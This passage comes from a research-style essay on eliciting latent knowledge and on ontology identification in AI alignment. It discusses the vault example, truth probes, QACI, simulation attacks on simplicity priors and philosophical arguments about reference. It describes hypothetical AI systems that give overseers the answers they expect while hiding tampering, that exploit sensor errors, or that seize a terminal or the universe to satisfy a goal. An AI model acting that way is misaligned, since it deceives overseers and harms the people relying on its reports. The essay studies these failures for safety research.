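| Nothing happens | Diamond on its pedestal | In the room | "Yes" | "Yes" | Yes |
| Clumsy theft | Thief carrying it out | Gone | "No" | "No" | Yes |
| Theft behind a false picture | Diamond on its pedestal | Gone | "No" | "Yes" | No |

The two reporters give the same answers in every case that people can label correctly, so they have the same training loss on those cases. Labelling mistakes would make training favour the simulator. If people mislabel 100 of 10,000 cases because the video misled them, the direct translator disagrees with 100 labels and the simulator with none.

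The human simulator is a link with no error on the labelled cases and the largest possible error on hidden thefts. Searching for highly rated videos leads towards those thefts.

### Richer data and extra penalties

Christiano and colleagues propose a training strategy, then try to describe a case that defeats it. In one strategy, a person operates the vault, tampers with it in ways that would fool an observer, and labels the results. If there are 100 software vulnerabilities, the operator might exploit number 9 while the observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90. Training would then penalise a reporter that imitated this observer, but not one that imitated a more careful observer who checked all 100. That second reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that nobody knows.

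AI assistants could teach people more physics so that people could label more cases. A gap may still remain between what the predictor has learned and what people understand, because gradient descent, which trains the predictor, may acquire knowledge with less computation than any process that has to produce human understanding. A more speculative strategy is to search directly for the change to people's model of the world that would most improve their predictions. The resulting model might have no variable for "diamond" or "robber", which would bring back the ontology shift.

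The alternative is to add a penalty that steers training toward the direct translator even when both reporters fit the labels. The table lists several proposals and how training could still produce the simulator under each. The last comes from the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge).

| Penalize reporters that | Why this should favour the direct translator | How the human simulator could still win |
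|---|---|---|
| Are complex | The simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning | If the predictor is big enough, the translation is more complex than that model |
| Read late steps of the predictor's calculation | The translator can answer once the predictor has located the diamond, before it has worked out the video | Tampering early in the plan may already settle what people will believe |
| Work with many different predictors | The translator depends on the details of one predictor, while the simulator needs only its videos | It can memorize one predictor and give nonsense answers for all others |
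| Give predictable answers | The translator's answers vary with facts that the video doesn't show | It can use the predictor's internal state as a random seed to pick a world that fits the video |

Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about a penalty on computation time. The simulator has to reason through the human model for each question, while the translator can reuse the predictor's existing inferences, and this advantage might grow with the predictor. The penalty would not help if the training questions needed only easy reasoning, and they left open whether someone could design a dataset hard enough. They also suggested comparing answers across cases. If two plans are almost identical but only one tampers visibly, a reporter that mentions tampering only in that one is shown to be simulating the human.

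These counterexamples show only that a strategy can fail. The Alignment Research Center wants a method that works however the predictor reasons, so it rejects a proposal after finding one plausible failure. Someone who needs a method for today's models could reasonably accept more risk. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues did not claim to know which of the two reporters gradient descent would find.

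*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a related result using causal influence diagrams, graphs that show how an agent's decisions affect other variables and its rewards. A training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents cannot guarantee an honest one, even if every evaluation in training is correct. The theorem supports the search for penalties, since some preference between agents has to come from outside the evaluations. It does not establish how likely a dishonest agent is. It also assumes that the developers and the agent agree on the set of variables in the environment, so ontology mismatch would be a further difficulty.

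*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a different source for that preference. The developers train a language model on examples from evaluators of varying reliability and tell it which kind of evaluator each example came from. Once the model is in use, they ask it for answers that an ideal evaluator would approve. No training example comes from an ideal evaluator, so the model has to extrapolate, either to the truth or to the views of a very careful human, and the examples may fit both.

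### Can a guaranteed method exist?

Alex Flint and his co-authors asked what would follow if somebody did solve this problem. They define an automated ontology identifier as an algorithm that takes a predictor and human answers from a limited set of easy cases, and finds a reporter that meets two conditions:

- Safety: it never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no".
- Generalization: it correctly answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

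The opposite error, answering "no" when the truth is "yes", is allowed. Apart from this, the safety condition is the kind of guarantee a link needs under optimization, because it covers every case. To give the algorithm a fair chance, Flint's group assumes the predictor's internal state contains enough information for a simple reporter of this type.

They then apply the algorithm repeatedly.

1. People label the easy cases, and the algorithm finds a reporter.
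2. The reporter's new "yes" cases are certain to be right, so they join the labelled set.
3. The developers train another predictor, perhaps on different sensor data, and run the algorithm with the larger set.
4. They repeat this for as long as they can find a suitable predictor.

If they can find one whenever some "yes" case remains, the process can only stop when the labelled set includes every "yes" case. All other cases are then "no", so a small set of easy answers has led to a correct answer in every case. Flint and his co-authors concede that they have not proved the process gets that far. Each round might add only one case out of a million. The guarantee against false "yes" labels must also be absolute. If each round had an independent 1% chance of adding one, the labelled set would have only a 13% chance of getting through 200 rounds without an error.

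They think the conclusion is too good to be true, because extending a concept to unfamiliar cases depends on what people value. Suppose surgery turns a dog into its exact mirror image. Its organs work perfectly, but its biochemistry is reversed, so it can't digest any food on Earth and starves. People who had asked only whether the dog was healthy would not want a system to answer "yes". A mirror-image diamond is still a perfectly good diamond. The final reporter would have to treat the two cases differently, even though the easy questions contained no information about people's values.

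They conclude that no algorithm can be guaranteed to do this from a finite, narrow set of examples, though they do not claim a proof. But they think people could find their own concepts in a network by studying it piece by piece.

One reader objected that a reporter need not answer every question. It could answer "ambiguous" for a diamond that someone has taken apart and reassembled, and the system could look for plans in which the diamond is clearly safe. Flint replied that a method has to determine where to stop, which also depends on values. Another reader suggested that an easy set might have a natural extension, such as everything that follows logically from it, within which no value judgements are needed.

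A more damaging objection is that Flint's group starts with questions that have an objective answer in every case, but the conclusion seems absurd only for cases such as the mirror-image dog, where the question's meaning is in doubt. If the set of cases excludes these, a perfect answer in all the others is less surprising. If it includes them, there was never much reason to expect a suitable predictor at every step. The argument therefore doesn't show that the vault problem is unsolvable, because Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to clear questions. But it does show that a method that works on clear questions might not detect when a question is no longer clear, and an optimizer could search for plans just beyond that point.

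### Truth probes on harder cases

Researchers can test a modest version of the idea on language models. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of activations, the numbers inside a network. With suitable weights, the sum is high for true statements and low for false ones. A probe trained on statements that people can check is a learned link from the word "true" to something in the model.

Early results were mixed. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023), which shares its name with the vault report, tested models trained to give untruthful answers in some contexts. Probes in the middle layers generalized well from easy to hard examples, and from contexts with truthful answers to those without. *New paper shows truthfulness & instruction-following don’t generalize by default* introduced a benchmark of 15 difficult changes between training and test data. The best method beat ordinary fine-tuning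 by only 8% and did no better on the most extreme changes.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reported that probes trained on simple statements in Llama-3.1-8B also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", though less well with "or" on some topics. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained a separate probe on each of several question-answering tasks and tested it on the others. Probes trained on one factual recall task also worked on others, but most probes did not work on a different kind of task. For most pairs of probes, the cosine similarity of the weights was below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular directions.

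Newer experiments help explain the failures. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple facts and then tested them on progressively harder tasks. The probes stayed accurate on other factual retrieval tasks but became much less accurate on most counting tasks and on arithmetic with more than one operation. On one counting task where they failed, a probe trained on that task could still tell true statements from false ones, so the activations contained the information but the original probes did not detect it. Once the model had to count over lists of three items, even probes trained on the task itself became less accurate.

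*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found something similar in Llama-3.3-70B. It measured probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true example above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own domain, and probes trained on any one of five types of truth also worked on the other four. But a probe trained on what the paper calls "expectation-inverted" lying scored about 0.28 on those five types, so it usually ranked false statements above true ones. A single probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one.

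That last result suggests that the variable exists, since one direction in the activations can track the truth in many domains. But the researchers found that direction by using labels from all of those domains, and in the vault, people have labels only for the easy domain.

A transfer score is also easy to misread. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published probes with a decoder that uses only the wording of the statements. Trained on "larger than" comparisons, this decoder got every "smaller than" comparison wrong, presumably because it had learned which number should come first. On the same test, the published probe scored 0.07 for a 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, hardly better than the decoder, and 0.55 for a 70-billion-parameter one. The score of 0.55 is far above what the wording alone would give, even though it is close to chance.

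*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct stress test. It compares two kinds of method that need no labels on the hard task. Easy-to-hard methods train on a simple labelled task, here statements about which of two numbers is larger. Unsupervised methods use no labels at all. One of them looks for a direction in which a claim and its denial get opposite, confident scores. A direction that tracks truth has this property, but so does one that tracks what a particular character believes.

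They took school maths problems, each with one right and one wrong solution, and added a sentence saying that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods, which ran on Llama 3.1 8B, by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The added opinion matters most here because a probe that follows a character's opinion makes the same mistake as the human simulator.

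In another test, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct. Every method except one type of ensemble, which combines many probes, produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) had shown that unsupervised methods can find only concepts that already stand out in the model. It used a task designed to be impossible, in which the researchers preferred whichever poem mentioned the sun but told the model only to pick the better poem.

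Canavan and colleagues also tested whether methods could separate safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones when 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, as is realistic when looking for rare attacks. None of the unsupervised or combined methods exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe, trained only on comparisons of numbers, reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter model. Although 0.87 shows strong transfer, it is still much too low for a link that an optimizer will search against, because the probe ranks a malicious sequence above a safe one in about 13% of pairs.

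The last test mixed maths problems with political opinions that have no right answer. A good method would give the opinions scores near the middle and keep extreme scores for the maths. Some methods scored above 0.8 on the maths, but none kept its extreme scores for the maths problems. Those problems accounted for less than 60% of the variation in scores, where 50% would mean that a method was about as confident about opinions as about maths. This matters for the replies to Flint, which rely on a reporter that recognizes ambiguous questions.

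Combining the two approaches, or averaging many probes, helped in some tests but did not reliably solve any of the problems. Canavan and colleagues did not test methods that fine-tune the whole model, and describe some of their datasets as unrealistic. These probing studies also measure errors on fixed sets of examples, without searching for cases that a probe gets wrong.

In all of them, the "hard" cases were hard only for the probe. The researchers knew the answers, so they could score it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that nobody can directly measure how well training on an easy task carries over to the real one if they can't evaluate performance on it. Canavan and colleagues give the example of a probe that looks for AI systems breaking the law in ways people would not notice. There would be no labelled cases to test it on, so its developers might not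 learn that it doesn't work until after a catastrophic failure.

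## Can a goal be defined without picking anything out of a model?

The approaches described so far require someone to find "diamond", or a person's idea of it, among the variables of a model. Some researchers think a goal can be defined without this step, in terms that stay the same whatever model the agent adopts, such as the agent's inputs or the result of a particular calculation.

### Goals about perceptions

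A robot that switches from classical to quantum physics still gets the same kind of bits from its camera, so a utility function defined on its inputs means the same thing before and after. De Blanc considers avoiding ontology shifts this way and notes that AIXI does so, since it maximizes the values on its reward channel. In his corridor example, the programmers could have given the agent a utility of 1 whenever its sensor reads "right end", and the agent would not have needed a map from five cells to four.

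De Blanc rejects this route because people build agents to make changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. A utility function on inputs must give the same value to any two worlds that produce the same inputs. He wants the utility function itself to distinguish such worlds, so that the distinction doesn't depend on an outside system that the agent may try to manipulate.

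The sensor has become the link that the numbered objection refers to. Discovering new physics cannot break this link, but an optimizer can still exploit the sensor's errors, as AIXI could by placing pictures of diamonds in front of its webcam. The problem gets worse as the goal gets more ambitious, because making a million real diamonds takes far more carbon and energy than making ten, while making a video of a million takes about as much as making a video of ten.

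A goal about one webcam's output also stops making sense when the agent gets a different webcam. The programmers could describe what any suitable camera should show, but Arbital notes that this may bring back the original problem of finding things in the agent's model.

A compromise is to show the agent labelled pictures and define diamonds as whatever caused the pictures. This definition refers to something beyond the camera, but it works only if people can find causes inside the agent's model. Arbital suggests limiting the agent to a readable family of models, such as dynamic Bayesian networks, which represent the world as variables that influence one another over time.

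Even in a readable model, a picture has many causes. If one camera took all the training pictures, the camera is as much a common cause of them as the diamonds are. Someone must choose which link in the causal chain the goal refers to. When several candidates fit, Arbital recommends that the agent ask its programmers instead of pursuing a weighted mixture of the candidates.

### Two replies from the forums

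In the discussion on Arbital's page, Christiano objected that the serious proposals are "indirect specifications", which define behaviour directly in terms of perceptions and don't try to find the programmer in the agent's model. He argued that an agent that had learned from experience what a "programmer" is could use the same mechanism after its model of physics changed. More likely, its beliefs about whom the word refers to would adjust automatically and help to shape its new beliefs about physics. Six months later he still thought the objection was serious, and reported that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had raised it independently.

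People seem to work this way. They could still recognize their mothers after physicists discovered quarks. The reply also works against AIXI-atomic, whose programmers wrote the type number of carbon into the goal by hand.

But the learning mechanism first has to find the right referent. Suppose an agent learns about programmers from messages typed at a terminal. "The person who types the messages" and "whatever makes text appear on the terminal" both fit all of that experience, and either reading could survive any number of changes in physical theory. An agent with the second reading could satisfy its goal by taking over the terminal. Learned reporters had the same difficulty with hidden thefts. Christiano himself accepted that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem.

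The other reply concerns agents that never change their ontology. Stuart Armstrong posted an informal typology of ontology crises in October 2011, which is listed on LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis* page. A commenter argued that an agent can never abandon its ontology if its programmers wrote its prior (the probabilities it starts with) and its utility function in the same terms, because every hypothesis it can consider is already in those terms. Surprising evidence will either confuse the agent more and more or lead it to model its observations in the old terms. Its utility function applies in both cases, whereas de Blanc's agent moves from one model to another.

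This is correct, and AIXI-atomic is such an agent. The same commenter conceded that the utility function might no longer correspond to reality as its designers intended. So the designers still have a problem, even though the agent does not.

An agent whose goal no longer refers to anything in our world isn't necessarily harmless. Another commenter imagined an AI system that cares only about moving one speck of dust on a distant planet, and only if the planet meets a very unlikely condition. That system would still take over the universe in case the speck exists.

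### A human inside the definition

A full indirect definition leaves it to an idealized process to determine what is valuable. Bostrom calls this approach indirect normativity. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), Christiano gave what he believed was the first precise goal of this kind that would not obviously lead to terrible results.

1. Researchers record one person's inputs and outputs in detail.
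2. They define H as the simplest mathematical model that reproduces the record.
3. They define an imaginary environment in which H has enormous computing power and all the time it needs to think.
4. The utility is the number that H finally outputs.

The AI system only has to reason about the result of this calculation, not carry it out, just as a person can tell that a long sum of even numbers is even without adding it up.

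The definition of the number does not refer to atoms, diamonds or people. H decides any questions that come up about carbon-14 or chimpanzees. New physics cannot change what the definition refers to, any more than it can change the millionth prime number.

Still, the number must depend on what the AI system does, or the system would have nothing to maximize. H therefore has to work out which universe the AI system is in and what happens there. The definition still has to be linked to a world, but H makes the link, with far more time and computing power than any programmer has. If H is a faithful copy of a thoughtful person, this is an improvement.

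Readers of the proposal warned that if H reasons about the AI system, the system's predictable behaviour might influence H to choose a definition that is easy to satisfy. One suggested precaution was for H to avoid reasoning about the AI system until H understands the matter well enough to do so safely.

The more basic link is in step 2. The researchers mean a particular person, but the definition refers to the simplest model that fits a record. The record covers ordinary situations, perhaps some weeks of conversation and tests. Step 3 then puts H in a situation no human has been in, with unlimited computing power and perhaps millions of years. Two models can agree on everything in the record and still behave very differently in that situation. This is extremal Goodhart, and it comes from the definition itself, before any AI system starts to optimize.

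*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that the proposal takes consequentialism for granted. Consequentialism is the view that an act is right or wrong because of its consequences. The essay suggests that the proposal may be bending ethics to fit the technology, since consequentialism seems the easiest moral theory to teach a computer.

Christiano's *Indirect decision theory* discusses a related definition, in which a person's judgement after idealized reflection determines utility. In one version, the person scores actions instead of whole worlds. Christiano left open whether that is a satisfactory replacement. The definition would still have to specify who the person is.

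Christiano never claimed that the 2012 proposal adequately solved the problem of controlling AI systems. By 2021 he was working on the Alignment Research Center's vault problem instead.

### A file instead of a brain

A computer file should be easier to identify than a human mind, because a file is a known string of bits. Orthogonal, an alignment research group, built its question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI) on this idea. A computer stores a long question file, and a person reads it and later stores an answer. The goal refers to what the person would have answered if the file had contained a different question.

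Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, turn this into mathematics. They call a file's string of bits a "blob".

1. The definition starts from all the universes that a universal quantum computer can simulate. Each has a starting state, and simpler ones get more weight. One of them should be ours.
2. In each universe, the definition considers pairs of programs. The first splits the state of the world into the blob and everything else. The second puts the two back together, possibly with a different blob of the same length. Short, fast programs get more weight.
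3. For each pair, the definition keeps the matching states of the world that are closest in time. This is meant to stop an attacker from producing copies of the blob later and having the definition pick those out.
4. It swaps in a new question, such as "return a good scoring of actions" padded with zeros. Versions of the world that share more of their past with the original get more weight.
5. It looks for an answer in the future of the altered world. A genuine answer carries a signature that is cheap enough for people to compute but too expensive for the AI system or the decoding programs.
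6. It reads the answer as a formula that scores actions, combines the scores from all the remaining hypotheses, and the AI system looks for the single action with the best total.

The formula can call the whole procedure again with another question, so the person can spread hard thinking over many intervals.

Step 2 links the words "the question" to a pattern of matter, and a small example shows why simplicity matters so much there. Suppose the question is 1011 and some other memory cells contain 0110. A program can read those cells and flip the bits where 1101 has a 1, which gives 1011. To insert the new question 0001, it stores 1100 in the cells, which the same flips turn back into 0001. The program passes every test even though the cells have nothing to do with the question.

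A program that reads unrelated cells has to contain the pattern, so it is four bits longer than one that reads the right cells directly. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so the wrong program gets one-sixteenth the weight of the right one. If there are 1,000 unrelated sets of cells with equally long addresses, the wrong programs together outweigh the right one by about 62 to 1. If the question is a million random bits, each wrong program is about a million bits longer than the right one, which makes its weight negligible and removes this kind of error almost completely.

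Copies can still cause an error. Suppose the computer keeps one copy of the question for the person to open and a backup that nobody reads. Neither copy needs a pattern. If the backup's address is three bits shorter, the backup gets eight times the weight. The definition then inserts the new question into the backup, and the person answers the old one.

The definition limits the damage in this case by counting an answer only if it works as a formula for scoring actions. If the person wrote something else in reply to the original file, this wrong hypothesis would be ruled out. Other copies, such as one that affects half of what the person sees, may be harder to exclude.

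Only one example, the real event in which somebody stored the file, shows which pattern of matter is the question. The preference for simple programs has to settle whatever that example leaves open. This link is narrower and more precise than one to "human happiness", but nobody has shown that its errors are bounded.

The AI system could also exploit the link by filling the world with fake questions and answers after its launch. To prevent this, Leake and Persson use two large reference files, one made before the question and one made after it but before the launch. The definition must locate the question before the second file. The files could include a full explanation of the plan, the AI system's own code and a copy of Wikipedia, which would also help the system work out where it is.

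Their formalization assumes that a suitable signature function exists without constructing one, and they are unsure how to combine the scores from different hypotheses. Averaging is simple, but a bargaining rule might stop one scoring function from threatening the others. *the QACI alignment plan* collects the project's posts, including those on locating blobs and on how such a system would run over time. The project's published goal is a mathematical specification that no AI system optimizes.

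### Distant agents and the simplicity prior

All these definitions depend on a prior that favours simple explanations, and other agents might influence which explanation is simplest. Arbital calls this Christiano's hack.

There may be a universe with simple laws that contains an advanced civilization. The civilization expects AI systems in other universes to reason with a simplicity prior, so it simulates many such systems and gives them the inputs that the real ones would receive. An AI system on Earth can't tell whether it is real or one of the simulations. Its camera data could come from a camera on Earth or from the civilization's computer, and both explanations fit the data perfectly.

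The shorter explanation gets more weight. The first has to describe our physics and then pick out one camera on one planet. The second describes simpler physics and the place where the civilization writes its output, and the civilization can choose a place that is easy to describe. This explanation must also specify which AI system to imitate, which adds length. If the first explanation takes 900 bits and the second takes 880, the second gets 2²⁰, or about a million, times the weight.

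The civilization can supply accurate inputs for years, so the AI system's predictions give no warning. But phrases in the system's goal such as "the cause of these pictures" or "the person who answered this question" now refer mostly to something the civilization controls. It could simulate a person whose answer suits it. The signatures in QACI wouldn't prevent this, because the civilization could compute them in the same way as the people it simulates.

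The two lengths in this example are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The attack also needs an AI system that can model distant superintelligences, and a civilization that thinks the effort worthwhile. A prior that penalizes long calculations makes the attack harder, because the civilization must first evolve and then run its simulations. In Leake and Persson's sketch, the weight of a later state of the world falls roughly with the square of the number of steps it takes to reach it. If the simulated data appear after a billion times as many steps, their weight falls by a factor of 10¹⁸, or about 60 extra bits. This penalty would defeat the 880-bit explanation, but not one of 800 bits.

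Leake and Persson also considered having the answers score whole worlds instead of actions. An AI system might then ignore simulations that somebody else controls, since it can influence very little of the future in them. They did not see how to make this work.

### Goals about computations

Another way to avoid the physics is to define what matters as a computation. If a human mind is a certain computation, new physics may reveal more ways to run it, but the definition stays the same. This approach still needs a rule for when a physical object runs a given computation. The memory example shows that the rule isn't obvious, because with a suitable pattern any cells can seem to contain any result.

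*Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, builds an answer into the theory of the agent. Each of the agent's hypotheses covers both the results of computations and the state of the physical world. One hypothesis might describe the world as atoms and another as quantum fields. For any hypothesis, a mathematical rule called the bridge transform determines roughly which computations the physical universe runs. The agent can locate itself by finding where the universe runs the agent's program.

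For example, a program P outputs 0 or 1, and nobody has worked out which. A physical screen shows a digit, currently 0. Applying the rule means keeping the screen as it is, changing P's output, and checking whether the hypothesis still allows the combination.

| Hypothesis | Combinations it allows | Could P output 1 while the screen shows 0? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screen displays P's output | P = 0 with screen 0, P = 1 with screen 1 | No | The universe must be running P |
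| The screen always shows 0 | P = 0 with screen 0, P = 1 with screen 0 | Yes | The universe need not be running P |

The full transform does this for many programs at once.

With ordinary probabilities, the rule counts nearly every program as running. Suppose the agent believes that the screen always shows 0 and that P outputs 0 or 1 with a probability of 50% each. If the rule changes every 1 into a 0, the output 0 has a probability of 100%, which contradicts the hypothesis. P would therefore count as running, although the screen has nothing to do with P.

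Infra-Bayesianism avoids this by using a set of probability distributions instead of one, so the agent can treat both outputs as possible without assigning them probabilities. The agent then plans for the worst case in the set. When the set includes every mixture of the two outputs, the altered version is still in it, and the rule gives the answer in the table.

Step 4 of the numbered objection was that a definition does not supply its own link. This theory does supply one for computations, and the link stays the same when the physics changes. Of these proposals, it answers the objection most directly, but it has drawbacks.

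The rule can establish that the universe must be running P, but never that it isn't. Even if a screen always shows 0, P might be running without leaving any trace on it. If its goal counted P as bad, an agent that plans for the worst would have to assume that P was running whatever it did. The theory therefore adds a monotonicity principle, under which an extra running computation never makes things worse.

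Most people would prefer that a mind in agony did not exist, and a monotonic goal cannot express this preference. In a review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* about a year after the original post, Kosoy called this the strongest objection and wrote that every solution she knew required "biting a strange philosophical bullet".

The goal must also be about computations. Diamond is a material, and no program is the obvious equivalent of a tonne of it. Minds fit the theory better, but it connects programs to physics without specifying how to connect a person to a program, so researchers still have to decide which program counts as Alice. If they choose the simplest program that matches a record of her behaviour, they are repeating step 2 of the 2012 proposal.

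An exact calculation is also infeasible for any realistic case. Twenty programs that each answer yes or no have about a million possible combinations of answers, and the transform has to cover sets of those combinations. The number of such sets has more than 300,000 digits.

By the time of her review, Kosoy had found no new problems with the framework but had made little progress on its open ones. She had spent most of the year on the related question of how much an infra-Bayesian agent loses while it learns which of several options is best. She still considered the theory her best guess about how an agent should reason about a universe that contains it.

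## Does fitting the data settle what a concept refers to?

For De Blanc's maps, the vault reporters and QACI's decoding programs, more than one link fits the evidence, so choosing between the links requires something other than the evidence. Several twentieth-century philosophers argued that some kinds of evidence would never be enough, however much we collected. Their arguments have an exact counterpart in statistics, and researchers have recently found a similar problem in neural networks, even though they can read every number inside a network.

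### Quine's rabbit

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a translator among people whose language no outsider knows. In the version in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, a rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The translator guesses that the word means "rabbit" and tests the guess by pointing at animals and asking "Gavagai?" The speaker agrees when the animal is a rabbit and disagrees when it is an owl.

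Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached rabbit part, such as an ear that is still on the rabbit. A second translator who writes down "undetached rabbit part" can therefore cite all the same observations. More pointing won't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. A translator could ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but only after working out which of the speaker's words means "the same". If that word means "part of the same rabbit as", the answers fit the second translation too.

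1. The only facts that could fix what a word refers to are facts about how its speakers are disposed to use it in observable circumstances.
2. Those facts fit several incompatible translations, as long as the translator adjusts the rest of the dictionary to match.
3. Therefore no fact settles what the word refers to.

Quine concludes that the translator's question has no answer, which is a stronger claim than that the translator can't find it. Premise 1 is the easiest to doubt in the case of AI, because a researcher can look inside a network as well as watch what it does.

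According to Reynolds, in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, Quine's favourite argument was a more general one that gives every object a stand-in. For example, the address of each house on a street could stand in for the house. "Number 12" would then refer to an address, and "is red" would mean "is the address of a red house". Every sentence about the houses would now be about their addresses, but would still be true or false as before.

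### Putnam's cat and Newman's list

The philosopher Hilary Putnam reached a similar conclusion about whole theories. His argument uses models in the logician's sense. Such a model assigns an object to each name and a set of objects to each general term, in a way that makes all the theory's sentences true.

1. Suppose a theory is consistent, allows for infinitely many objects and agrees with every observation anyone could make.
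2. Logic guarantees that such a theory has a model with as many objects as the world contains.
3. We can pair the model's objects one to one with things in the world, and let each term refer to the things paired with its objects.
4. The whole theory is then true of the world, even if this pairing is nothing like the one we had in mind.
5. Therefore neither the theory nor the observations pick out the reference we intended.

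Suppose "cat" refers to a certain cherry, "mat" refers to a certain tree, and "is on" refers to the relation that holds between the cherry and the tree exactly when the cat is on the mat. "The cat is on the mat" is then true in exactly the same circumstances as before, even though it is now about a cherry and a tree.

Putnam argued that we can't settle what "cat" refers to by saying it is whatever causes our experiences of cats, because a strange enough pairing of words with things can reinterpret the word "causes" too. The same argument would apply to Arbital's proposal to define diamonds as the cause of labelled pictures.

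In 1928 the British mathematician Max Newman made a related objection to Bertrand Russell's claim that we know only the structure of the external world. In Russell's view, we can know that physical things stand in some relation with a certain pattern, but not what the relation is.

1. The claim is that there is some relation among the unobserved things that has the pattern W.
2. In logic, any set of ordered pairs counts as a relation.
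3. If there are enough things, some set of pairs among them has the pattern W.
4. Therefore the claim tells us only how many things there are.

Suppose physicists conclude that three hidden particles differ in mass, so that "heavier than" puts them in order. Without the meaning of "heavier than", this conclusion says only that some relation puts three things in order. Listing a spoon, a shoe and a lamp is enough to meet that description. Votsis's *Is Structure Not Enough* presents Newman's challenge as a dilemma in which Russell's claim that we know only structure is either trivial or false. If Russell insists on a real physical relation and not just a list, he is claiming to know more than structure.

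Newman's paper went almost unnoticed until 1985, when Demopoulos and Friedman applied it to Ramsey sentences, which replace each theoretical term with "there is some property such that". According to *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013), such a sentence is true whenever the theory has a model of the right size that fits the observations. Zahar (2004), in *Ramseyfication and structural realism*, replies that the charge of triviality ignores the central role of observation in science. He is right that a Ramsey sentence can be false, since its predictions can fail. But if the 2013 account is correct, the sentence adds nothing about unobserved things except their number, and the link has to find those things.

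A definition of "goal" that describes only a role can have the same weakness. If the definition is "there is some variable in the network that does the following", and any pattern of activations counts as a variable, a big enough network may satisfy it for uninteresting reasons. De Blanc's maps avoid the worst of this problem because they connect states that the two models already contain and must be consistent with what each action does.

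The 2026 forum essay *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* suggests looking for a general result of this kind, based on Kant's argument that people can define God at only three levels of abstraction and that none of the definitions has enough content for a proof of God's existence. Someone might likewise list every level at which "agent" can be defined and show that each definition has too little content for the proofs that researchers want. For example, mathematicians can prove that two definitions of "computable" agree at the most abstract level, but a less abstract definition is needed to describe computation as something that chips or neurons do.

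The essay contains no such refutation and does not discuss reference. A note at the top describes it as incoherent and in the middle of a major revision. Its most useful suggestion is to ask how different a universe could be before a given alignment strategy stopped working in it. A purely mathematical definition of a goal would hold in any universe, so it needs a link to ours. Newman's argument shows that a purely structural definition has very little content, but researchers can also use observations and experiments on the system.

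### A rotation that no data can detect

Statistical models with latent variables have a version of this problem that we can calculate. Suppose a model explains photographs of apples by two latent variables, ripeness (z₁) and size (z₂). Each is an independent standard normal variable, so 0 means average. Their joint probability density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) · exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2).

This depends only on the distance from the centre, so the distribution is perfectly round. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees and define two new variables:

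w₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and w₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

Since w₁² + w₂² = z₁² + z₂², the new variables are also independent standard normals. Another model can use w₁ and w₂ as its latent variables, convert them back to z₁ and z₂, and then generate photographs just as the ripeness model does. The two models give the same probability to every collection of photographs, so no number of photographs can be evidence for one over the other.

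Suppose the programmers want ripe apples. They have the ripeness model in mind and tell an agent to maximize the first latent variable, but the agent has learned the turned model. Its budget is limited, so z₁² + z₂² can be at most B². The agent maximizes w₁ by setting z₁ and z₂ both to B/√2, which gives a ripeness of about 0.71B, or 71% of the ripeness B it would have reached by maximizing the intended variable. It uses the rest of its budget to make the apples bigger.

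The loss is about 0.29B, so it grows with the agent's budget B and reaches 29 at B = 100. The 2ε bound does not limit the loss here, because no fixed ε covers the error at every budget.

Other angles can be worse, because the share of the intended variable is the cosine of the angle. The share is zero at 90 degrees and −1 at 180 degrees, where the agent makes the apples as unripe as it can. With 100 latent variables and a random rotation, the share averages about 8% in absolute value and is as likely to be negative as positive.

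The budget also matters. If a unit of ripeness costs 1, a unit of size costs 0.99, and the agent spends a fixed sum, it will buy only size and the apples will be no riper than average.

### What makes the latent variables unique

If independent latent variables are not normally distributed, rotating them can make them dependent. Suppose two independent variables are each uniform between 0 and 1, so that together they fill a square. Rotating the square 45 degrees gives a diamond, and the coordinates of a point in a diamond are not independent. If the latent variables combine linearly to produce the data and at most one of them is normal, a statistician can use this to recover them, apart from their order, sign and scale.

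This fix fails when the model can be non-linear. Suppose an apple is at the 90th percentile for ripeness and the 50th for size. We can replace the percentiles with the corresponding standard normal values, 1.28 and 0, and rotate these by 45 degrees to get 0.91 and −0.91. Converting back gives the 82nd and 18th percentiles. If we do this for every apple, we get two new variables that are uniform and independent like the old ones, but each depends on both ripeness and size.

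*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) proves a theorem of this kind for two or more independent latent variables. A representation is disentangled if it keeps the true factors separate. Locatello (2021), in *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, explains that a representation that is disentangled for one model must mix the factors of an equivalent model, so that a change in one factor changes all of the learned variables. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that this holds even with unlimited data, and concludes that learners need explicit supervision, implicit supervision or an inductive bias, which is a built-in preference for some solutions over others.

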